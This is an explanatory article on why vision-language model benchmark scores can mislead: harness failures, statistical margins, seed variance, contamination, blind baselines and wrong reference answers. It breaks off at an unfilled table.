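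Records of individual answers could resolve this by showing which 80 or so questions account for the difference. Such records are becoming available. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathVista MINI* page has 253,207 right-or-wrong results from 263 models on the 1,000 questions, about 96% of the 263,000 possible.

The disagreement is large enough to change a ranking. In the LMMs-Eval results, InternVL 1.5 is 4.2 points ahead of XComposer-4KHD, a smaller open model that scored 57.3%. A table that combined XComposer's score from LMMs-Eval with InternVL's self-reported 53.5% would put InternVL 3.8 points behind.

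### When shared software underrates a model

Running every model through one harness subjects them all to the same procedure, but that procedure can fail for one model and work for the rest. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 1.7% on RealWorldQA, or 13 right answers out of 765. This is one such failure, almost certainly caused by the format of its answers.

A partial failure is harder to spot than a score below chance. In the same results, Idefics2-8B, an open model from Hugging Face, scored about the same as the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT on DocVQA (73.4% to 74.4%) and well above it on MathVista (48.0% to 34.4%). Yet it scored only 26.4% on ChartQA and 25.5% on RealWorldQA, less than half of LLaVA-NeXT's 54.8% and 57.8%. Such a poor result on charts would be surprising for a model that can read documents and do mathematics with diagrams. It may reflect a real weakness, but someone should read the model's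 replies before concluding that it does.

Qwen-VL-Chat and Idefics2 both come from teams that had no part in LMMs-Eval, which fits the idea that evaluators set up familiar models better. But LMMs-Eval also produced an implausible score of 28.6% on ScienceQA for the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT, so the LLaVA team's own models had problems too.

Tailoring the setup to each model would prevent many of these failures. But Epoch AI points out that an evaluator who keeps customising the software for each model risks optimising for the test, and that this makes results harder to compare.

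### Evidence in the developers' favour

The best systematic check of self-reported scores concerns text. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with its own runs of the same models:

| Model | Self-reported | Epoch AI's run |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
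| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch also included Mistral Large. Mistral had not reported a score for that model, so Epoch compared its own result with another evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed, which was 2.7 points lower.

Six of the seven self-reported scores are slightly higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. Epoch's standard errors are between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so the check could easily miss an inflation of a point or two in any one model. But the check does make large exaggerations unlikely for these models on this benchmark. Epoch also found no evidence that developers had used majority voting without disclosing it, which would have been an easy way to raise their scores.

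The result may not carry over to image benchmarks. An evaluator running GPQA Diamond has few choices to make beyond the prompt and the sampling settings, and Epoch found that varying these for one recent reasoning model, gpt-oss, made no statistically significant difference. A ChartQA score also depends on image size, how units are treated and the numerical tolerance. Epoch also tested only one model from each company.

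There is no equally broad check for image benchmarks, but smaller checks are encouraging. Zhang and colleagues reproduced LLaVA-1.5's GQA scores and InternVL 1.5's ChartQA score almost exactly, and Mistral reproduced LLaVA-OneVision's MathVista score once it used a suitable prompt. When outside evaluators got much lower scores, it was usually because they didn't know about a setting or didn't use it. In these cases, the developers had reported their model's score under favourable conditions, and readers made a mistake when they compared it with a score from less favourable conditions.

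Some outside teams avoid the problem by comparing only models that they ran themselves. In 2026, *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B on images and text, updating only a middle block of the language model's layers. On average over the paper's image benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5 reached 98.9% of the performance it had when all the layers were trained, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 reached 100.4%. Training only the layers outside that block gave 93.7% and 98.0%.

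An unsuitable prompt would probably lower the scores of both versions of a model, so it would have little effect on this comparison. But readers can't use the percentages to confirm or refute the developers' published scores. The LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 baseline also differs from the released model, because the team retrained it on 780,000 examples instead of the original 22 million.

### A radiology benchmark that ran the wrong prompt

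Even an evaluator with no stake in the models can test something other than what the results table describes. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) examines the files of a small pilot study, apparently Kozłowski's own. The study was meant to compare two prompts, A and B, by having five model families write reports on 30 chest X-ray examinations, which required 300 replies.

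For the Claude model, all 60 replies came from a third prompt, C. The program had already copied the default prompt when a later line replaced the original, so the copy didn't change. The files and the analysis still labelled the replies A and B, but any difference between the two groups was variation between runs of the same prompt.

The software also reversed light and dark in four of the X-rays given to the models, because it treated the lowest value as black when their format uses it for white. One X-ray was a side view, although the study was supposed to use only front or back views, and four had no recorded view. The 30 examinations came from only 28 patients.

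Two of the 300 reply files were empty, although the log listed them as successful, and one more was missing. Another language model then converted the reports into findings, but it received only the first 4,000 characters of each, which cut off five reports. Nobody had checked its readings against a person's.

The statistical analysis also contained a mistake. The program removed missing results separately for each combination of model and prompt, then shortened the lists to equal length. As a result, after the first gap it compared one model's result on one finding with another model's result on a different finding. When Kozłowski corrected this, the number of significant differences rose from 18 to 20 out of 45 comparisons.

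That repair fixed the arithmetic but not the study, because no calculation can recover replies to a prompt that the model never received. Kozłowski withdrew the model ranking and the claims about the prompts. The public archive still contained old model names and results, because its files had not been updated when the manuscript was corrected.

This was one small pilot, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. The finding about the Claude prompts is an inference from the code, because nobody had kept the requests sent to the company. No one else has repeated the audit.

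## How large must a gap be before it means anything?

Two equally good models will almost never get exactly the same score, even when one evaluator tests both correctly under the same protocol. A gap is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than chance would usually produce. Chance affects a comparison in four ways:

- The benchmark's creators could have chosen other, equally suitable questions, and a model might have found those easier or harder.
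- A model that samples its replies may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.
- A judge model may give the same reply a different grade the next time.
- Developers who train a model again with another seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, get a slightly different model.

Repeating a test shows how much replies and grades vary, but not how much the score depends on the choice of questions, because the questions stay the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right, model B gets 52, and each model repeats its own answers exactly every time. B wins every repeat, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the result.

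### The error in one score

The standard error estimates how far a score typically lies from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For right-or-wrong grading, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a score is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. MMMU's validation set has 900 questions, so a model that scores 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 900) = 0.0167, or 1.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 3.3 points, which gives a range of 46.7% to 53.3%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. If the model answers each question once, the formula already includes the effect of random decoding.

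The formula treats the questions as if they were drawn at random from a larger pool, but of the 445 benchmark papers that *Measuring what Matters* reviewed, only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions. The interval leaves out any error from an unrepresentative selection of questions, so the real uncertainty about the underlying ability is usually larger.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

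If two models both score about 50% on MMMU and a reader treats the results as independent, the two errors combine:

standard error of the gap = √(standard error of A² + standard error of B²)

This gives 2.4 points, so a gap must reach about 4.6 points for its 95% interval to exclude zero, which is the usual test of statistical significance. A reader who has only two published totals can't calculate a more precise threshold.

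Someone with the individual answers can, because both models answered the same questions. Questions that both got right or both got wrong contribute nothing to the gap. A paired comparison therefore depends on the share of questions that only one of them got right, called d here. If g is the gap, the formula becomes:

standard error of the gap = √((d − g²) ÷ n)

Suppose the models disagree on 20% of the 900 questions, with one right and the other wrong, and the gap is 3 points. Then one model alone was right on about 104 questions and the other alone on about 76. The standard error is 1.5 points and the interval is 3 ± 2.9 points, which barely excludes zero. With 10% disagreement, the margin would be ± 2.1 points. Two models whose successes were unrelated would disagree on half the questions, which brings the margin back to ± 4.6 points.

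Real pairs of models often disagree on more questions than the 20% assumed in the example. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs on text benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired gap is usually about as large as that of a single score. On MMMU, two such models would disagree on about 25% of the questions, and the margin of error would be 3.3 points, slightly more than a 3-point lead. Two versions of the same model usually disagree less, which makes small improvements easier to detect.

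A test that can just confirm an observed gap of 3 points will still often miss a true one. With 20% disagreement and 900 questions, a true 3-point advantage would produce a significant result only about half the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap 80% of the time:

questions needed = 7.85 × variance of the per-question difference ÷ g²

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes about 969 questions. The example scores each question by the probability a model gives to the right answer, which varies less than a right-or-wrong grade. If answers are instead graded right or wrong, and the two models' grades differ on 20% of questions, the same formula gives about 1,740.

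LLaVA's record score on ScienceQA shows why individual answers matter when comparing two systems. With GPT-4's help, LLaVA beat Multimodal-CoT by 0.85 points on 4,241 questions. If the two results were independent, the lead would have to be about 1.15 points to be significant. In a paired comparison, 0.85 points would be significant if the systems disagreed on fewer than about 8% of the questions. The LLaVA paper reports their accuracies but not how often they disagreed, so readers can't tell whether the lead was significant.

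If two equally good models were compared on 27 independent benchmarks, chance alone would produce one or two significant gaps on average. A single significant win in a long results table is therefore weak evidence, especially if someone picked it out after seeing the results.

### Why small benchmarks are weaker still

MM-Vet has 218 questions. At a score of 50%, right-or-wrong grading would give a margin of error of 6.6 points for one model and 9.4 points for the gap between two independent results. MM-Vet's judge awards partial credit, which makes the margins somewhat smaller.

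The error bars published for *MM-Vet* cover only the variability of its judge, GPT-4. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's grades varied even at temperature 0, so they graded every reply five times. They list 26.4 ± 0.1 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and 23.8 ± 0.6 for the 7-billion-parameter version, a gap of 2.6 points. The choice of questions adds a margin of up to 5.9 points to the larger model's score. The successor, *MM-Vet v2* (2024), also repeats the grading five times and lists GPT-4o at 71.0 ± 0.2. Repeated grading by one judge also leaves out the differences between judges, which can be much larger.

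The uncertainty is greater on LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), which has only 60 questions. The best model that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested got 51.7% right, with a margin of error of 12.6 points. Calculating the margin for the benchmark's relative score requires a different formula, but that score depends on the same 60 questions.

The 60 questions in LLaVA-Bench share 24 images. A model that misreads an image will probably get several questions about it wrong, so the 60 answers carry less information than answers to 60 unrelated questions would. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how often answers in the same group are right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. In the worst case, if all questions about the same image had the same result, the margin of error for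 LLaVA-Bench would be about 20 points.

A large study can look far more precise than it is if it treats answers about the same image as independent. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* reports a score of 43.0% for Gemini's fast mode, with an interval from 41.9% to 44.1%. That interval treats each letter E as a separate observation, though each chart has 61 of them. When all the letters on a chart pointed the same way, Gemini nearly always gave the same answer for every letter. The width of the interval implies roughly 130 charts. If each chart counted as one observation, the margin of error would be almost 9 points instead of about 1.

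The usual 95% interval is too narrow when a test has few questions, even if the questions are unrelated. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that the interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The interval also fails at extreme scores, so a model that gets all 20 questions right would have a score of 100% ± 0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case would run from about 84% to 100%.

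### Running the same model again

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine text models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed for sampling replies. Scores varied most on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. In a later set of ten runs, one small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 0.3 points over three runs.

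This variation undermined several reported improvements. The OpenRS developers had trained that DeepSeek model further and reported large gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.9% for one OpenRS model on AIME'24, almost the same as the original model's score. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same original, scored 37.0%, which was still clearly higher than the original. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

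Hardware also affected scores. One OpenRS model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of this could be leftover sampling variation, because with a standard deviation of about 6 points per run, chance would typically spread five ten-run averages over about 4 points.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce statistical noise. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes most of the variation between runs, but it can increase the variation between questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the benchmark. With sampling, the variance is 1/12 from differences between questions plus 1/6 from random replies, or 1/4 in total. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always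 right or always wrong. This removes the variance from random replies but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

Sampling several replies to each question and averaging their grades reduces the variance. In the same example, two replies per question reduce it by a third and four reduce it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many replies are sampled, because the differences between questions remain.

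Averaging over several replies per problem works best when the two models' results are also paired by problem. For models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a gap must be 11 points to be significant if the results are treated as independent and each model gives one reply per problem. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

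### Training the same model again

Variation between training runs matters when a researcher claims that a new connector or dataset improves LLaVA, because the gain might disappear with a different random seed. It doesn't matter to someone choosing between two released models, who will use those exact models.

SR (2025), in *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks*, trained LLaVA-1.5 five times with different seeds and measured the spread across a suite of 14 benchmarks. SR also repeated the second training stage of InternVL2.5 in four sizes, five times each, since the data for its first stage is not all public. The table gives standard deviations in points for some of the benchmarks, next to the standard error that the formula above gives for LLaVA-1.5's score:

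| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error from the questions | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion, five seeds | InternVL2.5, 8 billion, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 14,233 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| GQA | 12,578 | 0.4 | 0.20 | – |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| VizWiz | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| MM-Vet | 217 | 3.2 | 1.08 | 3.09 |
| V*, position questions | 76 | 5.7 | 4.22 | – |

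On V*, which tests models on small details in high-resolution images, the spread of 4.22 points corresponds to about three questions. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 usually changes a score less than a new set of questions would. VizWiz is an exception despite its 4,000 questions, perhaps because retrained models differ in how readily they reply "Unanswerable", which would change many answers at once.

When two models are trained once each, the gap between their scores has to be about 2.8 times the spread across seeds to stand out from seed variation. That is 0.6 points on GQA and 3.8 on VizWiz. LLaVA-1.5 gained 10.6 points on GQA from GQA's own training questions, far more than chance would explain. Its high-resolution version gained 3.9 points on VizWiz, which is barely above that threshold if the 13-billion-parameter model varies as much as the smaller one. SR notes that papers often credit gains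 of 0.5 to 1 point to changes in a model's design.

Fixing the seed did not remove the variation, because the training software gives slightly different results each time. Five runs of LLaVA-1.5 with the same seed still had a standard deviation of 0.62 on ScienceQA, and five of the larger InternVL2.5 had one of 1.25.

These estimates are rough. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, so the difference between the standard deviations of 1.08 and 3.09 on MM-Vet could be chance. The paper mentions jumps of up to 5% on DocVQA from software variation alone, but its largest standard deviation there is 0.46, and five runs with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 1.5 points. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 58.3% on TextVQA in the runs with different seeds but 55.3% in those with a fixed seed. That gap is more than ten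 times the spread between seeds, so some other setting probably changed.

### Consistency from one attempt to the next

A model's average score can stay steady while its individual answers change, which matters to someone who asks a question only once. In the eye-chart study of July 2026, up to three operators gave the same charts to the same commercial models with the same prompts. For charts whose letters all pointed one way, the researchers compared the direction each operator's model reported most often. These directions always matched for Claude's fast mode and for the thinking modes of GPT and Grok, but matched only 60% of the time for Claude's thinking mode and 50% for Grok's fast mode. The study had few operators. They also did not always record the model version, so an unannounced update could explain some of the mismatches.

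Consistent answers can also be wrong. Gemini's fast mode reported the same direction for every letter on a uniform chart in 96% of trials, but it identified only 43.0% of letters correctly overall.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of reliability, with 544 questions that are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed across repeated attempts and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

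Much of that drop comes from requiring several successes. A model with an independent 97% chance on each attempt would get four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to a company that plans to run a task unattended, because it reflects how often occasional errors would interrupt the work.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if any of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. This made the benchmark harder than a random selection, so its scores don't measure reliability on easy questions in general. The benchmark also has only 136 groups, so a score of 85.8% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The best of the five models is probably more consistent than the worst, but smaller gaps between them could be due to chance.

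### How many papers give error bars

Kelly and colleagues report 95% intervals, but most papers don't. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, mostly for text, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rate may differ for reports on new models. SR writes that most vision-language models are reported with a single number for each benchmark.

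Miller singled out Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models as a notable exception because it gave confidence intervals, but argued that they were probably too narrow for reading tests, since they were calculated without accounting for questions that shared a passage. Wang points out that on HumanEval the intervals extended about 7 points in each direction. By that method, two models would have to be about 10 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant, and many of the report's comparisons fall short of that. A paired comparison could have detected smaller gaps using the same replies.

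## Were the models trained on the test, and do they need the image to pass it?

Two models' scores can reflect different abilities even when the test protocol is the same and the gap is larger than chance would explain. One model may have been trained on the test questions, and another may infer the answers from the wording without using the image. Some reference answers are also wrong, so models gain points by making the same mistakes.

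### Practice questions and leaked questions

Developers can legitimately train a model on a benchmark's training split, the practice questions that the benchmark provides. LLaVA-1.5, for example, was trained on GQA's training split. Contamination means that the training data contains test questions, test images or near copies of them. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score is poor evidence of how it would do on a new question.

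The line between the two isn't always clear, because benchmarks share images. POPE, VQAv2 and LLaVA's original training examples all use photographs from COCO. A developer who never used POPE may still have trained a model on its photographs, paired with different questions.

Outsiders usually can't measure how much of a test leaked into a model's training data. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) calls an exact count impractical, because many developers name their data sources without releasing the data, and may have altered the questions or images before training. The paper instead uses technical reports to identify where a training source and a benchmark might overlap. For LLaVA-1.5, it flags two image-captioning benchmarks, COCO Caption and NoCaps.

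### Searching LLaVA-NeXT's training data

LLaVA's developers publish most of their data, which makes a direct search possible. Zhang and colleagues searched LLaVA-NeXT's training data, excluding the part that came from users, for overlap with more than 20 benchmarks. For text, they looked for shared 8-grams, runs of eight consecutive units, usually words. They ignored any 8-gram that occurred more than ten times in the training data, since stock phrases would match everywhere. For images, they used a program to turn each picture into a sequence of 32 tokens and looked for eight consecutive tokens in common. They interpret such a match as an overlap of about a quarter of the picture.

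| Benchmark | Image overlap, % | Text overlap, % |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 68.6 | 26.5 |
| VQAv2, validation | 46.2 | 2.9 |
| POPE | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| DocVQA, validation | 36.1 | 4.1 |
| GQA | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| AI2D | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| MMMU, validation | 2.7 | 3.6 |

LLaVA-NeXT's training data explains the high figures. It included material from ChartQA, VQAv2 and DocVQA, as well as COCO photographs, which account for the overlap with POPE.

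None of these figures proves that the model memorised answers. Two bar charts from the same website can share a background and layout but show different data. Zhang and colleagues found identical images in the training data and in ChartQA, but they also found pairs that only looked similar. Even an identical photograph may have come with a different question, and a model can't learn whether there is a fork on the table from a question about the colour of the fridge. A more direct test would compare the model's accuracy on overlapping questions with its accuracy on equally hard ones that don't overlap.

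Low overlap doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, either. A typical POPE question, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", has seven words. If the software counts whole words, such a question can't contain an 8-gram, so POPE's 0.0% overlap is almost no evidence that it is clean. VQAv2's questions are also short, which may be why its text overlap is only 2.9% even though LLaVA-NeXT trained on that dataset. The search also left out the underlying language model's earlier training text, which could include some of the exams and textbooks that MMMU's questions come from.

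Writing new questions avoids the need to search training data. Zhang and colleagues built LiveBench, which takes questions from current pages of more than 60 news sites and forums. In September 2024, GPT-4o scored 92.0 on it, LLaVA-OneVision-72B 75.0 and LLaVA-1.5-7B 30.2. They suggest that older benchmarks made open models look better than they were because the benchmarks were simple, fixed or contaminated. We can't tell from these scores which cause was responsible, because reading a news page is a different task from most of the older ones. GPT-4o also graded the answers, which may have raised its own score.

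*MMBench-Live* (2026) also relies on continuous renewal. It cites controlled experiments in which even limited contamination inflated scores, especially those of larger models. Contamination can therefore distort a ranking even if every model has seen the same leaked questions.

### LLaVA-1.5 with the image withheld

A blind baseline is the score a model gets when the evaluator withholds the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMStar, showed how high it can be. One question in an existing benchmark asked for the shape of "the round dirt circle". The MMStar team tested 16 vision-language models with and without images, along with the language models inside them, and defined two measures:

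gain from the image = score with images − score without images

leakage = score without images − score of the original language model, or 0 if this is negative

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, whose language model is Vicuna:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Vicuna alone | LLaVA-1.5, no image | LLaVA-1.5, with image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 24.2 | 58.9 | 64.1 | 68.7 | 4.6 |
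| AI2D | 23.8 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 55.6 | 6.9 |
| MMMU | 22.1 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 34.4 | 4.5 |
| SEED-Bench, images | 24.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 65.6 | 28.1 |
| MMBench | 0.0 | 10.3 | 19.5 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored about the same on ScienceQA and SEED-Bench, but the image added 4.6 points on the first and 28.1 on the second. Its ScienceQA score mostly measures Vicuna's existing knowledge of school science.

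The leakage measure is less reliable. The paper's most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model that scored 43.6% on MMMU without images and 44.8% with them. Its language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%, so the leakage is 17.9 points. But Mixtral scored 35.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points. On SEED-Bench, the language model in Monkey-Chat, another model tested, scored 7.6%, far below chance, but 32.6% with two examples, which would cut the leakage from 28.5 points to 3.5. Much of the apparent leakage therefore comes from language models that refused to answer or used the wrong format. The rest could come from leaked test questions or from legitimate training on similar ones.

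To build MMStar, the team gave 22,401 questions from six benchmarks to eight language models without the images. They discarded every question that more than two models answered correctly, and three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. None of the 22 language models they tested on MMStar scored above 26.4%, and guessing would score 24.6%.

### Making guessing harder

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) changed MMMU in three steps. They first gave its questions, without images, to four language models ten times each, and removed the questions that at least three models usually got right. They then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. Finally, they made a second version of each question as a screenshot or photo, so that the model has to read the question from the image.

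| Model | MMMU, validation | Filtered, 4 options | 10 options | Question in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| InternVL2-40B | 55.2 | 47.4 | 36.3 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3 | 33.7 | 19.4 | 14.6 |

Adding options lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.7 points, from 64.7% to 54.0%. Fewer lucky guesses alone would have lowered it to about 59%, so the other five points were probably lost because some of the added wrong options were plausible enough for the model to choose them over the right one.

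The screenshots instead test whether a model can read a question and reason about it at the same time. LLaVA-OneVision-72B leads InternVL2-40B in the first three columns but trails by eight points in the last. Yue and colleagues average the last two columns to get the overall MMMU-Pro score, which puts InternVL2 ahead by 34.2 to 31.0. LLaVA-OneVision trails overall because of its weakness with screenshots, but a reader who sees only the overall scores could easily conclude that it had been guessing more.

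*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista and adds two to each. One tests whether the model can recognize what is in the image, and the other tests whether it has the necessary knowledge. A model gets credit for "genuine accuracy" only if it answers all three correctly. On the original MMMU questions, GPT-4o scored 54.9% with images and 46.1% without. Its genuine accuracy on the same material was 25.1% with images, almost three times the 8.7% it scored without them.

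The name "genuine accuracy" is too strong, though. Requiring three right answers lowers any score. GPT-4o got 63% of all the individual questions right and passed 30% of the triplets. A model with an independent 63% chance on each question would pass 25%. A wrong answer to an added question also doesn't show that the model guessed the original one. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly calculates an angle in a triangle but miscounts the triangles in the diagram. The angle question gives all the information needed, so GPT-4o could solve it properly without counting the triangles.

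### Frontier models without images

Newer models still do well on these tests without the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks with the visual input removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing picture in detail as if they had seen it.

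The detailed results for MMMU-Pro, in its four-option version, cover three of the models. The last column gives their scores, with images, on the questions that none of the three had answered correctly without them:

| Model | No images | With images | Gain | With images, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 36.4 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 28.1 | 67.1 |
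| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 18.4 | 68.2 |

MMMU-Pro excludes questions that language models could answer without the image in 2024, but this kind of filter goes out of date as models improve.

Asadi and colleagues stress that each model's score without images was higher than the number of points it gained when images were added. That comparison counts lucky guesses as ability. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, and subtracting that leaves GPT-5.1 with 23 points from text and 28 from images, and Gemini 3 Pro with 20 from text and 36 from images. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro still gets more points from the text than from images. Gemini 3 Pro also looks better when blind scores are taken into account, since it has the lowest score without images and the highest with them.

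The filtered scores need similar care. The filter removed 75% of the questions, but if three models guessed at random, at least one would pick the right option on 58% of all the questions, so the filter would have removed most of the benchmark even if every question had required the image. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places after filtering, but the new gap of 1.1 points on 428 questions is well within the margin of error.

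On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, the filter reduced GPT-5.1's score from 61.5% to 15.4%. The score fell below chance because the filter had removed every question that the model guessed correctly from the text alone, so whenever it made the same guess on a remaining question, it was wrong. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

Scores without the image also depend on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, and better in five, than without those instructions. Benchmark creators who screen their questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss many that it can answer without the image.

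A model may also get a low blind score because it declines to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to point out blank or unrelated images. On MMStar, the share of replies that treated such an image as real evidence fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the right image stayed within one point. The questions were the same before and after, so a low blind score from a model that tends to decline doesn't show that a benchmark requires vision.

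The need for the image varies widely between subjects. Across the ten kinds of material that Ahmed and colleagues used, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames, the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 points. Some recent benchmarks do require the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing it lowered the scores of six open models by between 34 and 61 points on the basic version of each question. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) repeated its blind test three times. The model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once but only four of them every time, so most of its successes were luck.

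### Leakage, guessable options or knowledge?

A model may score well without the image because it has memorised the questions, because the options give away the answers, or because it knows the subject. The blind score alone doesn't show which. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and replacing the questions helps only with memorisation unless the new ones are also designed differently.

There is some evidence of leakage. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt significantly raised accuracy, which suggests the models had learned something about those datasets. They may have learned the test questions, or just habits of the question writers that also appear in the public training split. New or private questions would remove any advantage from having seen the test, but not necessarily the advantage from knowing those habits.

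The second advantage can be large. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading vision-language models they tried and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned from patterns in the questions and options, not from leaked test questions, which is a reason to be cautious about any large gain from a training split.

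To check whether the answer options give away the correct one, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) withholds both the image and the question and asks the model to pick the most plausible option. A score well above chance then has to come from the options themselves or from the model's memory of them.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) looks for patterns in test questions by training a blind model on the text of some questions and testing it on the rest. This training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, two benchmarks with questions built from templates. Removing the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench lowered a trained blind model's score from 44.7% to 32.0%.

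Another remedy is to make the wrong options more plausible. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to name the object in each photograph. It chose the reference label 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random, and 90.7% when they were categories an image classifier often confuses with the right one. When it had to choose from all 1,000 categories, it scored 74.7%.

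MMMU seems to be a different case. The training test found few patterns in it, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. One MMMU question asks for the five stages of a virus infection shown in a figure. A text-only model replied that it couldn't see the image, then correctly picked the option with the standard order. Writing new questions of this kind wouldn't make the image necessary, because a model could answer them from general knowledge too. The answer would have to depend on the figure, which could, for example, show the stages out of order. The training test also can't rule out leakage on MMMU, since memorising one answer wouldn't help a model with the next question. Testing a model on newly written exam questions about the same topics would be a better check for leakage.

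Knowing the usual order of an infection's stages is also useful to a student who asks about a diagram. Such questions can stay in a benchmark meant to measure how well a model solves college problems, but they make the score misleading when someone presents it as a measure of vision.

### When the reference answer is wrong

POPE takes its reference answers from COCO's labels, which list the objects in each photograph. In *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. One photograph labelled as containing a motorcycle showed a scooter.

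They corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. The table gives F1 averaged over POPE's three sets, with each model's rank:

| Model | Said yes, original test | F1, original answers | F1, corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
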